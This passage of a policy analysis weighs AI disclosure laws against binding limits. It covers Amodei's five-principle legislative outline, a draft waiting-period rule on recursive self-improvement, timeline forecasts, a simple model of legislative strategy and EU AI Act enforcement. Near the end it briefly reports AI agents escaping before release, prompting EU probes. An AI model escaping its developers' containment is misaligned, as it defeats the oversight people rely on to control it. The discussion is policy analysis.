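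All of these rules must also identify the models they cover. LawAI, the policy institute where Charlie Bullock works, recommends computing thresholds as a first filter, with a capable body to keep them up to date. Counting computing operations is much easier than measuring danger, but people still disagree about where to set the threshold. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, includes the complaint that Anthropic's draft bill sets it at 10^25 operations when today's leading models use about 10^27. Anthropic's June framework used the same figure but added a financial test with a $500 million threshold, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Such a test exempts small companies even if the computing threshold is too low.

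### How the companies' own thresholds have fared

Companies have used capability thresholds for several years, so their experience is the best evidence on whether a legislature could write one.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, matched safeguards to levels of capability, and the company pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is weak support for waiting to write binding limits, because the reported reason is competition, not problems with measurement. A law that bound every American developer would remove much of that competitive pressure.

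On September 1, 2026, OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework, and it began releasing the model two days later. Only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

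The threshold led OpenAI to restrict the model, which supporters of thresholds can count as a success, but OpenAI alone decided that the restrictions were enough. The Tribune reports that Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted Astra removed from public use if the company could not guarantee its safety. No official had clear authority to rule on the disagreement. OpenAI was able to classify its model, so a lack of measurement does not explain why the consequence was mild.

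A company can also leave its strictest promises out of the framework that a regulator can enforce. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. California penalizes a company for breaking the framework it files under the law, so promises that appear only in the Responsible Scaling Policy may have no legal force.

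Measurement is a more serious problem for thresholds set above what today's models can do. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of tasks it can complete half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and said its current tasks don't give reliable estimates above 16 hours.

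Suppose a law barred the release of models with a time horizon above 40 hours. Nobody could enforce it with this test, because a 20-hour model and a 60-hour model might get similar scores. An eight-hour limit would be enforceable, because the test still separates models above and below it, but it would cover models that companies have already released. To stop more capable models without withdrawing current ones, legislators would need a test that works beyond the current frontier, and none exists for time horizons. The time horizon also measures general ability, mostly at software tasks, so a law would need further evidence to connect it with danger.

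### Amodei's outline for a law

Amodei used to argue that it was too early for strict rules, and in a June 2026 essay he defended having held that position in 2023 and 2024. He wrote that nobody knew at the time what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so early laws might have imposed "pointless or low-value compliance requirements" and missed the worst dangers. He cited his company's scaling policy as evidence, according to The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026).

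Amodei's view changed mainly because of the speed of progress. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes how, in four years, models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Anthropic's policy framework of the same name concludes that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient". Faster progress makes waiting riskier, but it does not make a model's dangers easier to measure, so the older argument still applies to any rule that depends on measuring them.

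On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, offered "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation". He argues that the risks depend on how companies build AI, including whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) and Hot Air summarize the five principles:

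1. *Risk assessments.* A company would assess a new frontier model before training it and before using it internally, as well as before release. It would also disclose serious incidents.
2. *Testing and auditing.* Government agencies, or outsiders they license, would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. The government could block the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, and also its training or internal use, under a defined procedure.
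3. *Embedded evaluators.* Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, as bank supervisors do.
4. *A speed limit.* For "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. An agency could lengthen the wait.
5. *Pacing.* An agency would set capability thresholds with matching safety and security requirements, and block models that crossed a threshold without meeting them.

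The power to block, the waiting period and the pacing thresholds are binding limits, while the assessments and evaluators mainly supply the information needed to enforce those limits. Amodei also wants federal law to be "primarily" a floor (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*), and he would not let companies escape liability merely by complying with it.

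Pacing is the part of Amodei's outline that goes furthest. Orders under the FRONTIER Act require an imminent catastrophic risk, whereas Amodei's agency could block a model because its safeguards lagged behind its abilities. Pacing is also the least finished part. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* points out that the outline proposes no threshold values.

According to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, OpenAI has suggested measuring progress by *perplexity*, which is how badly a model predicts real text, and has published the perplexity of its base models over time. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but a base model has not yet been trained to act as an agent, so two models with the same score could differ greatly in how well they hack. *Being Against Handoverism*, also by Mowshowitz, reports that the OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak thinks keeping control of AI would require a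 cap on the rate of progress, but knows no good way to set one.

### The objection that the outline is too weak

Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. According to Common Dreams, Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI replied that the proposed waits are "too fast" and that nothing in the outline would keep progress from "dramatically accelerating". Sanders and Casar, who want to outlaw superintelligence, also consider a slowdown inadequate.

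As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a frontier-advancing model to improve later ones, a shorter wait than the one Amodei wants in law. The mathematician Olle Häggström says he is nearly speechless at how inadequate this is. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes for the sake of argument that self-improvement would need six more generations of Claude to reach the level that worries him. On that assumption, waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. A legal wait would add much more time than the voluntary one, but its value would depend on what safety researchers could finish in 18 months.

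Bullock agrees with much of the essay but doubts that Anthropic will act on it. The company has promoted only one federal bill, its October draft, which he says did none of the "sensible things" in the essay. To test the company, he suggests writing the strong bill that Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

### A waiting period written as a rule

A direct ban on *recursive self-improvement* might seem simpler than a waiting period. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines the term as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". But a company could evade a ban on that by having one employee approve each step. A waiting period covers partly automated research too, which makes it a better candidate for a first draft:

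| Element | Draft rule | Is it precise? |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had more than $500 million in revenue last year | Yes, SB 53 already uses both figures |
| Forbidden act | For 90 days after training ends, using a model that advances the frontier for research to improve another frontier model | No |
| Exception | Security and safety work that the company logs before starting | Partly |
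| Proof | The company logs every task the model performs, and embedded evaluators may inspect the logs | Mostly, if the logs are complete |
| Penalty | $10 million for each day of forbidden use, and the 90 days start again | Yes |

Restarting the waiting period matters more than the fine, because a company worth more than a trillion dollars might pay the fine to get ahead. Forbidden use on all 90 days would bring a fine of $900 million.

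The phrase "after training ends" is ambiguous. Suppose a company finishes the main training run in January and refines the model until April. If training ends in January, the wait expires around the time the finished model is ready, so the rule barely delays the company. If training ends with the last change to the model, every small update restarts the wait. A better draft would forbid the use from the start of training until 90 days after the company first puts the model into general use, and would not count later updates that use less than a set amount of computing.

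The phrase "advances the frontier" brings back the capability test that the rule was meant to avoid. Drafters could replace the phrase with "any new model above the computing threshold". That would delay some models that don't advance the frontier, but the company and the regulator would know on the first day whether the rule applied.

The hardest phrase to define is "research to improve another frontier model". An engineer might ask the new model to fix a bug in data storage software that the next training run might also use. Deciding whether this counts means judging the engineer's purpose. Drafters could instead forbid the model any access to the code, data and machines used to train other models. A ban like this may be practical, since Mynavi News reports that Anthropic has begun to require tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive work. But it would also block some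 safety research, and an engineer could still ask the model for advice and type in the answer by hand.

Even the improved draft relies on the company's own records. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that government and industry jointly develop verification technology and build a "fully verifiable data center", which suggests that outsiders cannot yet check such claims independently. Embedded evaluators would help, but Mowshowitz says companies have not given them full employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets.

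A precise rule can also be too weak. While the new model waited, the company could keep using the previous one to help develop AI. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Yoon's objection concerns how much the rule would restrict, so better wording cannot answer it.

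### Where the "not yet" argument applies

There are strong reasons to wait before setting caps on the pace of AI development, which has no agreed measure, or capability thresholds that existing tests can't assess. The reasons are weaker for thresholds that existing tests can assess. The main problem with those so far has been that companies decide for themselves what happens when a model crosses one.

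Legislators can mostly write rules on security and containment without a theory of AI risk. They can require restricted access to model weights and have outsiders try to steal them, as Amodei's outline proposes. If the outsiders succeed, the safeguards have failed. However, the task is so large that a rule demanding flawless security would put every developer in breach. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues during its recent push.

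For a waiting period, the main unknown is how long it should last. No study shows that 90 days is better than 60. Legislators often choose numbers without that kind of proof, as California did with its threshold of 10^26 operations, and an agency could adjust the wait as researchers learned how long they need to examine a new model.

The federal government doesn't need a general theory to stop a model, and it has already stopped some. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department cited national security and used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The restriction ended within weeks after informal negotiations. The paper cites the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider this kind of presidential action less transparent, accountable and stable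 than a statute. A law could specify who may order a suspension, on what grounds, and how the company could appeal. It would not settle what counts as an "unacceptable risk", so officials would still face the problem of measuring risk, but for one model at a time.

Much then depends on what happens when the tests are inconclusive or late. An AI developer's June 2026 blueprint would require a federal evaluation before release, but the evaluator could not block the model, and the company could release it if the deadline passed. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's markup of the blueprint, concludes that such a requirement is binding only to the extent that the agency has the staff and tools to keep up. If the law instead kept the model off the market until the evaluation was finished, the same lack of knowledge would delay the company's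 release.

Both the AI Futures Project researchers who criticized Amodei's outline and the people who want to wait before setting limits think nobody can reliably determine a model's future dangers. The researchers conclude that companies should not yet build the models, while those who want to wait conclude that legislators should not yet restrict them. Better tests would narrow that disagreement, but until they exist, legislators have to decide who bears the risks of this uncertainty.

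## Is there time to go from reporting to limits?

A slow route to limits does little harm if dangerous systems are decades away, but a lot if they are a year away. Two legislators could agree that a reporting law will lead to a limit in about seven years and still disagree about whether to start with the reporting law, because one expects the worst dangers in 2028 and the other in 2050.

### How long earlier governments took

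The table shows how many years passed between each disclosure rule and the binding rule that followed, counting from adoption to adoption.

| Disclosure rule | Adopted | Binding rule adopted | Years between | Binding rule took effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxics Release Inventory, US | 1986 | 1990 | 4 | In stages over the next decade |
| Cigarette warning, US | 1965 | 1970 | 5 | 1971 |
| Ship emissions, EU | 2015 | 2023 | 8 | 2024 |
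| Trans-fat labels, US | 2003 | 2015 | 12 | 2018 |
| Modern Slavery Act statements, UK | 2015 | None by 2019 | More than 4 | – |
| Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, US | 2009 | No cap by 2026 | 17 so far | – |

In four of the six cases, a binding rule followed the disclosure rule, after seven years on average. That average is too optimistic because it leaves out the two cases in which no binding rule followed. Across all six cases, four binding rules were adopted over about 50 years when one could have been, or 0.08 a year. Even that rate is probably too high, because well-known cases are not a random sample.

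California adopted SB 53 in September 2025, so a limit would come between 2029 and 2037 if it took as long as those in the table. Legislators can move faster once they have data. Congress rewrote the law on toxic air pollutants 19 months after EPA published its first national totals. California's first summary of incident reports is due in 2027, so at the same pace a law would pass between August 2028 and July 2029.

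AI legislation has moved faster than most of these precedents. Illinois added yearly audits less than ten months after Newsom signed SB 53. No state that began with a disclosure law has yet adopted a limit on releases.

### How soon limits might be needed

The AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes detailed forecasts, shortened its timelines three times in 2026. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an *automated coder* from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

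The change in November was much larger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. The term means, roughly, that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also see a 35 to 65 percent chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028.

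Their main reason was a report by METR, which spent 11 weeks examining AI development inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's best guess is that AI's help with research accounts for about 80 percent of the current speedup, as Luisa Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. From this, Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, the chance of this happening by November was less than 4 percent even in their most aggressive model.

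Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. But in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it.

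Requiring AI developers to disclose how much AI speeds up their own research could help settle how much time there is to go from reporting to limits. SB 53 does not require them to publish this. OpenAI argues in *Research acceleration* (2026) that AI labs should have to track and report such indicators.

OpenAI's agents have improved quickly from a modest starting point, according to the company's own figures. Between March and October 2026, their estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Naam, who thinks the forecasts are far too aggressive, points out that reliability matters too. After adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools, he estimates that AI reaches 80 percent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. Benchmark-based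 estimates are 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure.

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. The length of task that models can complete has recently doubled about every four months, according to the AI Futures Project and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, performance on real work would reach today's benchmark figures in about 20 months, but Naam finds that it is improving much more slowly.

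Small differences in the doubling time produce large differences in growth over the time legislation takes. METR (2026) put the doubling time at about seven months from 2019 to 2025. A length that doubles every seven months grows about 116-fold over four years, the shortest interval in the table, while one that doubles every four months grows about 4,000-fold.

Neither projection is reliable. METR had measured human completion times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. In his analysis, going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, so a steady doubling time does not mean steady progress.

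In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements on November 20, adding longer and more open-ended tasks. One task asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. That result is a reason to doubt that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in 2027, because such a system would have to choose good research questions as well as write code.

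These objections apply more to the April forecast than to the November one. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026) had already looked for alternatives to task length, partly because nobody knows what length would correspond to an automated coder. Their November forecast depends mainly on METR's estimate for Anthropic, so the redactions are a bigger weakness.

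Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) from April 20 to May 11, 2026, and their median date for artificial general intelligence, or AGI, was 2050. Lee (2026) reports in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the institute's definition requires AI to outperform the top tenth of experts in 90 percent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. This standard is demanding, and the panel answered before the Hugging Face attack and METR's report.

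The panel's record suggests that its forecast of 2050 may be too late. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. However, a person who underestimates next year's benchmark scores could still be right about how long AI will take to do most office work.

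The people who worry most about AI disagree about 2027, but their consensus is that the extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He argues that a plan needs to work whether the crucial events happen in 2027 or later.

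None of these dates is exactly the deadline for a limit. A model could help an amateur make a biological weapon long before AI outperforms experts at 90 percent of office work, so a limit on releases may be needed well before AGI. A waiting period on using new models for AI research has to start before those models do most of the research. Even someone who accepts the 2050 median could think some limits are urgent.

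### A model of the two strategies

The earlier comparison of a disclosure law with a binding limit left out timing. A small model can include it. Suppose that supporters of limits can run only one campaign in the next legislative session, and choose between two strategies:

- *Limits first.* They campaign for a limit now and win with probability *p*. If they lose, a limit arrives later at a yearly rate of *h*₀.
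- *Disclosure first.* They campaign for a disclosure law and win with probability *r*. A limit then arrives at a yearly rate of *h*₁. If they lose, it arrives at *h*₀.

At a yearly rate of *h*, the chance that a limit arrives within *T* years is 1 − e^(−hT). A rate of 0.05, for example, gives a 5 percent chance in one year and 39 percent in ten. The chances of having a limit within *T* years are therefore:

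Limits first: p + (1 − p)(1 − e^(−h₀T))

Disclosure first: r(1 − e^(−h₁T)) + (1 − r)(1 − e^(−h₀T))

The following numbers are invented only to show how the model works. The campaign for a limit has a 15 percent chance of success (*p* = 0.15), and the campaign for a disclosure law has a 70 percent chance (*r* = 0.7). Without a disclosure law, limits arrive at a rate of 0.05 a year. The last three columns of the table use different yearly rates at which limits arrive after a disclosure law: 0.15 for the defenders' view, 0.08 from the historical cases, and 0.03 for the critics' view that disclosure makes limits less likely.

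| Deadline | Years from December 2026 | Limits first | Disclosure first, *h*₁ = 0.15 | Disclosure first, *h*₁ = 0.08 | Disclosure first, *h*₁ = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 1 | 19% | 11% | 7% | 4% |
| Mid-2028 | 1.5 | 21% | 16% | 10% | 5% |
| End of 2031 | 5 | 34% | 44% | 30% | 16% |
| End of 2036 | 10 | 48% | 66% | 50% | 30% |
| End of 2050 | 24 | 74% | 89% | 81% | 57% |

On the defenders' assumptions, limits-first is better at one year and disclosure-first is better at ten. The strategies are equally good at about 2.4 years, or the spring of 2029. Setting the two formulas equal gives the general rule for this crossing point:

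T = ln(r / (r − p)) / (h₁ − h₀)

With the invented numbers, this is ln(0.70 / 0.55) / 0.10, or 2.4. Disclosure-first is better only beyond this point, and only if a disclosure law is easier to pass than a limit (*r* above *p*) and raises the rate at which limits arrive (*h*₁ above *h*₀). If *h*₁ is below *h*₀, as the critics claim, disclosure-first is never better, however long the wait.

At the historical rate of 0.08, the crossing point moves to about eight years. But the six cases provide little evidence about *h*₀, because all of those governments had passed a disclosure rule. Estimating *h*₀ would require data on similar governments that had not, such as Denmark, which limited trans fat without a labeling stage. The crossing point depends on the difference between the two rates, and nobody has measured that difference.

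The formulas also treat a limit as taking effect the day it passes, although companies usually get time to comply. If the deadline is mid-2028 and a law takes a year to come into force, legislators have six months to pass it. The chance of success is then 17 percent for limits-first and 6 percent for disclosure-first on the defenders' assumptions.

If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, neither strategy is likely to produce a limit in time. Anyone who accepts their forecast should therefore care less about the order of the two laws than about raising *p* or gaining time without a new statute. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause first and an international agreement afterwards. A pause would push back the deadline, which is fixed in the model.

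### Early rules, double campaigns, shocks and repeal

The model treats every limit as equally good. A limit that legislators write without evidence from company reports might miss the worst dangers or restrict harmless models. Suppose it does only a fraction *v* as much good as a limit written with that evidence. With the defenders' numbers and a one-year deadline, disclosure-first becomes the better choice if *v* is below about 0.55. *v* could be that low for a capability threshold for models that no existing test can assess. It is much less likely to be that low for a rule that keeps agents off the internet during testing, because company reports would add little to what an inspector needs to know.

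Supporters can also pursue both laws, trying for a limit and settling for a disclosure law if that fails. With the defenders' numbers, this gives a 25 percent chance of a limit after one year and 71 percent after ten, better than either strategy alone. California's legislature did something similar when it passed SB 1047 and then, after the veto, SB 53. But an available compromise could make the limit easier to refuse, as may have happened in New York. If the fallback lowers *p* from 15 percent to less than about 9 percent, pursuing both does worse than limits-first at one year. At ten years it still does better, even if *p* falls to zero.

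In the three states that already have disclosure laws, supporters no longer have to choose a first step. If a campaign for a limit there still has a 15 percent chance of succeeding and *h*₁ is 0.15, the chance of a limit is 27 percent after one year. The important question is whether the existing law has changed either number.

Constant yearly rates are also unrealistic, since proposals for limits became much more common after the Hugging Face attack. The rates can instead be calculated from how often serious incidents happen and how often legislatures respond with a limit. If a serious incident happens every two years on average, and a legislature without a disclosure law responds with a limit 10 percent of the time, *h*₀ is 0.05. If a legislature with such a law does so 30 percent of the time, *h*₁ is 0.15. These are the defenders' numbers again, but now the dispute is about how legislators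 respond to an incident.

If incidents become more frequent, both rates rise. With two serious incidents a year, *h*₀ is 0.2 and *h*₁ is 0.6, and the crossing point falls from 2.4 years to about seven months. Disclosure-first would then have a 37 percent chance of producing a limit within a year, compared with 30 percent for limits-first. So if faster progress also causes more alarming incidents, short timelines do not always favor limits-first. This argument does not hold if the first serious incident is the catastrophe the limit was meant to prevent.

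Finally, legislatures can repeal limits. New York replaced its ban on dangerous releases about three months after the governor signed it. At a repeal rate of 0.1 a year, a limit has a 90 percent chance of lasting one year but only a 37 percent chance of lasting ten. The risk of repeal therefore makes passing a limit early much less valuable to someone who expects the critical period in the late 2030s, but it matters little to someone who expects that period in 2027.

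If a federal disclosure law met all three conditions for blocking later limits, *h*₁ would fall almost to zero. With the other numbers unchanged, the chance of having a limit after ten years would be 12 percent under a disclosure-first approach and 48 percent under a limits-first approach.

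## Designs that tie reporting to later limits

How quickly a limit follows a disclosure law depends partly on how legislators write the law. They can schedule a limit in the law or make it harder to treat reporting as the last step. The table lists six ways to do this, using the critics' four mechanisms (attention, reassurance, legal closure and symbolic compliance).

| Device | How it works | What it answers |
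|---|---|---|
| Trigger clause | A stated finding or date automatically brings a stricter duty into force | Attention, partly reassurance |
| Dated duty to make rules | An agency must issue rules by a deadline | Attention |
| Expiry date | The law, or its bar on other laws, lapses unless legislators renew it | Legal closure |
| Floor preemption | Federal law displaces only weaker state laws | Legal closure |
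| Audit with consequences | A bad audit brings a penalty or blocks a release | Symbolic compliance |
| Power to update | An agency can tighten the rules without a new statute | Legal closure through outdated definitions |

### Triggers and deadlines

In a 1984 law on hazardous waste, Congress required EPA to set standards, group by group, for how companies must treat such waste before disposing of it on land. If EPA had no standard for a particular waste by May 8, 1990, nobody could dispose of that waste on land. Waste companies therefore had a reason to want the standards, and EPA finished the last group that May.

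A deadline is weaker when a regulator missing it has little effect on the industry. The 1990 Clean Air Act amendments gave EPA ten years to set standards for toxic air pollutants. If a standard was more than 18 months late, plants had to apply for individual limits. EPA missed the final deadline for dozens of industries, and in 2002 it changed its regulations to give plants more time to complete their applications.

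The threat of a later limit can also secure disclosure before the limit applies. For more than a decade, China kept American inspectors from checking the audit firms of Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020, Congress ordered a ban on trading in any company whose auditor the inspectors could not check for three years in a row. In December 2022, before the ban had applied to any company, the American audit regulator announced that it had gained full access.

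That trigger depended on whether inspectors got in, which was easy to establish. An AI trigger based on a model's abilities is harder to apply, since existing tests cannot measure the strongest models well, and it rewards developers for testing badly. A legislature could avoid both problems by barring the release of any model that outside evaluators could not test.

Legislators may not let a strict default take effect. If an AI agency missed its deadline and that kept every new model off the market, companies would ask for an extension and probably get one.

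### Expiry dates and floors

An expiry date helps the side that can do without the law. If preemption of state laws expires, companies need Congress to renew it, so supporters of limits can ask for something in return. But companies can wait for a reporting duty to expire. Legislators who want limits should therefore put an expiry date on the preemption clause but not on the reporting duties. The 1965 cigarette act did roughly this, since its ban on requiring warnings in advertising ended in 1969 while the warning on the pack remained.

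Congress can also miss an expiration date. A federal law that protected companies from lawsuits when they shared information on cyberthreats lapsed on September 30, 2025, although industry wanted to keep it, and Congress took six weeks to revive it.

Floor preemption, as in Trahan's outline for the FRONTIER Act, allows stricter state laws but does not create any. States' ability to exceed the federal floor is also less secure if they need permission to do so. For example, the Clean Air Act lets California set stricter vehicle standards than the federal ones, but only with an EPA waiver. In June 2025, Congress and President Trump revoked three of these waivers, including the one for California's plan to end sales of most new gasoline cars by 2035.

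### Audits and agencies

The yearly audits in Illinois help prevent symbolic compliance, but a bad report carries no penalty of its own. Legislators could add one by barring a company from releasing its next model until it corrects any material deviation the audit found. Similarly, Britain bars people from driving most cars more than three years old unless the cars have passed a yearly test.

Raising the stakes also increases the pressure on auditors to be lenient. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit. In a two-year experiment, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard,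 and the factories cut their pollution. Illinois forbids audit fees that depend on the findings, but AI developers still choose their auditors.

The American state laws give agencies little power to tighten rules later, and an agency with that power can usually loosen rules too. California's agency can only recommend new definitions each year, and New York's office can add reporting duties but not set a danger threshold. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* that a federal bill introduced by Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner on September 24 would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day.

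### The EU's power over general-purpose models

The EU AI Act comes closest to combining these devices for frontier models. Its duties for *general-purpose models*, the kind behind chatbots, mostly concern documentation, evaluation and reporting. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), every developer must document certain information, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including biological and chemical incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control.

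Companies can show that they meet these duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, led the drafting of this voluntary code. In August 2025, the Commission issued an opinion that the code meets the Act's requirements (CADE Project, *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*), but Meta refused to sign. The Commission is likely to trust signatories more and to request more information from other companies.

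As under SB 53, each company decides what level of risk is acceptable, but the European Commission can act if it disagrees. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model and then ask for changes. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, it can ask a company to restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. It can ask for measures to reduce a risk only if its evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm.

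The article uses the word "requests" for these orders, but a company that refuses one can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph estimates that 3 percent would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

The Commission can also turn a developer's offer to reduce a systemic risk into a legal obligation and close the case. This answers the complaint that a company can rewrite its own framework when a threshold becomes inconvenient, though how much it achieves depends on how demanding the accepted promises are.

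In the earlier example of a model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the Commission could keep the model off the European market but not the American one. No national regulator in the EU could step in if the Commission hesitated, because the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) confirms that the Commission has exclusive power over general-purpose models.

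### How the Commission has used its powers

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical compliance dialogues as the AI Office's "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers, describes supervision before August as very cooperative.

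The office sent its first formal requests in late August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content or taken part in the informal talks.

The summer's hacking incidents led to further requests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents, and that the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who expect the Commission to open proceedings against both companies in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.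 No fine or restriction had followed by early December.

The EU has already gone further than California by demanding answers about the incidents, but it is less clear whether it can penalize the companies. The AI Act exempts research, and lawyers told reporters that this exemption covers testing. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the exemption covers the incidents, the Commission's powers, which are strong for models on the market, are weak for models that escape before release.

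Other constraints are practical. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that models already on the market when the duties began in August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the most advanced models as small, and cites a report recommending at least 160 staff for this work by 2030. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is building its own secure environments for testing models. Using the powers could also worsen relations with the United States, where Trump has accused the EU of targeting American companies.

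### The delay of the high-risk rules

The EU's duties with fixed start dates have been less reliable. Most of the AI Act's requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, were due to apply from August 2, 2026. A law that took effect six days before that deadline postponed them to December 2, 2027. It also delayed the requirements for AI built into regulated products by a year, to August 2, 2028. Its preamble cites late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities as reasons.

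The Commission originally proposed that the rules for stand-alone systems start six months after it confirmed that the standards were ready, and no later than December 2027. Slow work on the standards would have postponed the duties, so a company that wanted more time would have had no reason to speed up the work. Under the American waste law, by contrast, companies faced a stricter rule if the standards were late.

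The same 2026 law added a ban, effective December 2, 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban is partly a result of another device, the review clause, which requires the European Commission to check every year whether the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses need changing. The first review, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), identified the lack of such a ban in May.

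But the review probably did not cause the ban. Legislators adopted the ban seven weeks later, too soon for the report to have started the process, and a January scandal over sexual images made with xAI's Grok had already drawn attention to the problem. The review examined 3,791 incidents from an OECD database built mostly from press coverage, and it did not use disclosures that the Act requires.

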